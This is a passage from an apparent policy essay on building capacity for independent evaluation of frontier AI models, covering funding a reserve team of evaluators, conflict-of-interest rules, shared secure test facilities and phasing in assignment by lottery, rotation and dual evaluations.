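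The UK AI Security Institute already does some of this work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, and it appears in three rows of the table of testers. But it still depends on developers' cooperation. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, the institute could not verify that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they did. An evaluator of last resort needs a legal right to test the final version, because otherwise a developer could refuse it access too.

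### Training and sharing experts

New evaluators will probably ease the shortage in other fields before they ease it in biology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects them to start with automated tests, which software can grade. Its guide for new evaluators leaves out expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Biological testing relies heavily on both, so it should get money and training first.

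A common fund could pay for a reserve team of evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose asking each leading developer to contribute at least about $10 million to a private fund. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including equipment, a reserve team of 12 would cost $3 million a year, less than a third of the smallest contribution. The fund should pay the team even when it has no test to run, because an evaluator whose staff are always busy cannot take over when rotation or a conflict of interest removes another evaluator.

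Finding the 12 people would be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the extra income. People without accreditation could do limited technical tasks while they learned. Some of these academics will hope to work for a developer later, so those who judge results should agree to a waiting period before joining a company they have tested.

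Governments could also borrow experts from universities and private companies. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of accredited specialists under contracts agreed in advance, so that a public body could call on them quickly when several developers released models at once. Staff on loan from a developer would be a poor choice for testing that developer's models or its competitors', because they might want their employer to pass or a competitor to fail. They could instead teach evaluators how to run large models or help build testing tools.

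A shared test facility would help small evaluators most. Fernhill may have excellent biologists but not the secure computers needed to handle a model without safeguards. If a neutral body ran the facility, developers could send the model there, and several evaluators could test it without each building a secure site. The facility could also disconnect its computers from the internet by default, which might have prevented the incidents involving Irregular. A flaw in its security would affect every developer, though, so outside experts should regularly try to break into it.

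### Adding rules as supply grows

Legislators could introduce some rules immediately and the rest once there are enough evaluators for a particular risk.

| Condition for each risk | Rules to introduce |
|---|---|
| None | Disclosure of all ties, inspection of every major report, and bans on pay tied to results, new safeguard design contracts and lead assessors' shareholdings |
| Every developer has at least two eligible evaluators | Assignment by lottery |
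| Every developer could also change evaluator without exceeding anyone's capacity | Rotation |
| Evaluators have room for twice as many full evaluations as there are developers | Two separate evaluations |

A regulator would need reliable numbers to apply these conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. Such reports would be more useful than the annual federal report on the IVO market planned in the FRONTIER Act, because an evaluator can lose its spare capacity within weeks. They should count only the people available to evaluate each risk who have no conflicts of interest.

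Conditions based on supply have one serious weakness, which is that developers that dislike a rule could delay it by hiring evaluators' best staff or refusing to work with new entrants. Each rule should therefore have a final date, perhaps three years away, when it takes effect even if evaluators are still scarce. After that date, a developer without an eligible private evaluator would have to accept the public one. Any exemption should cover a single release and come with published reasons.
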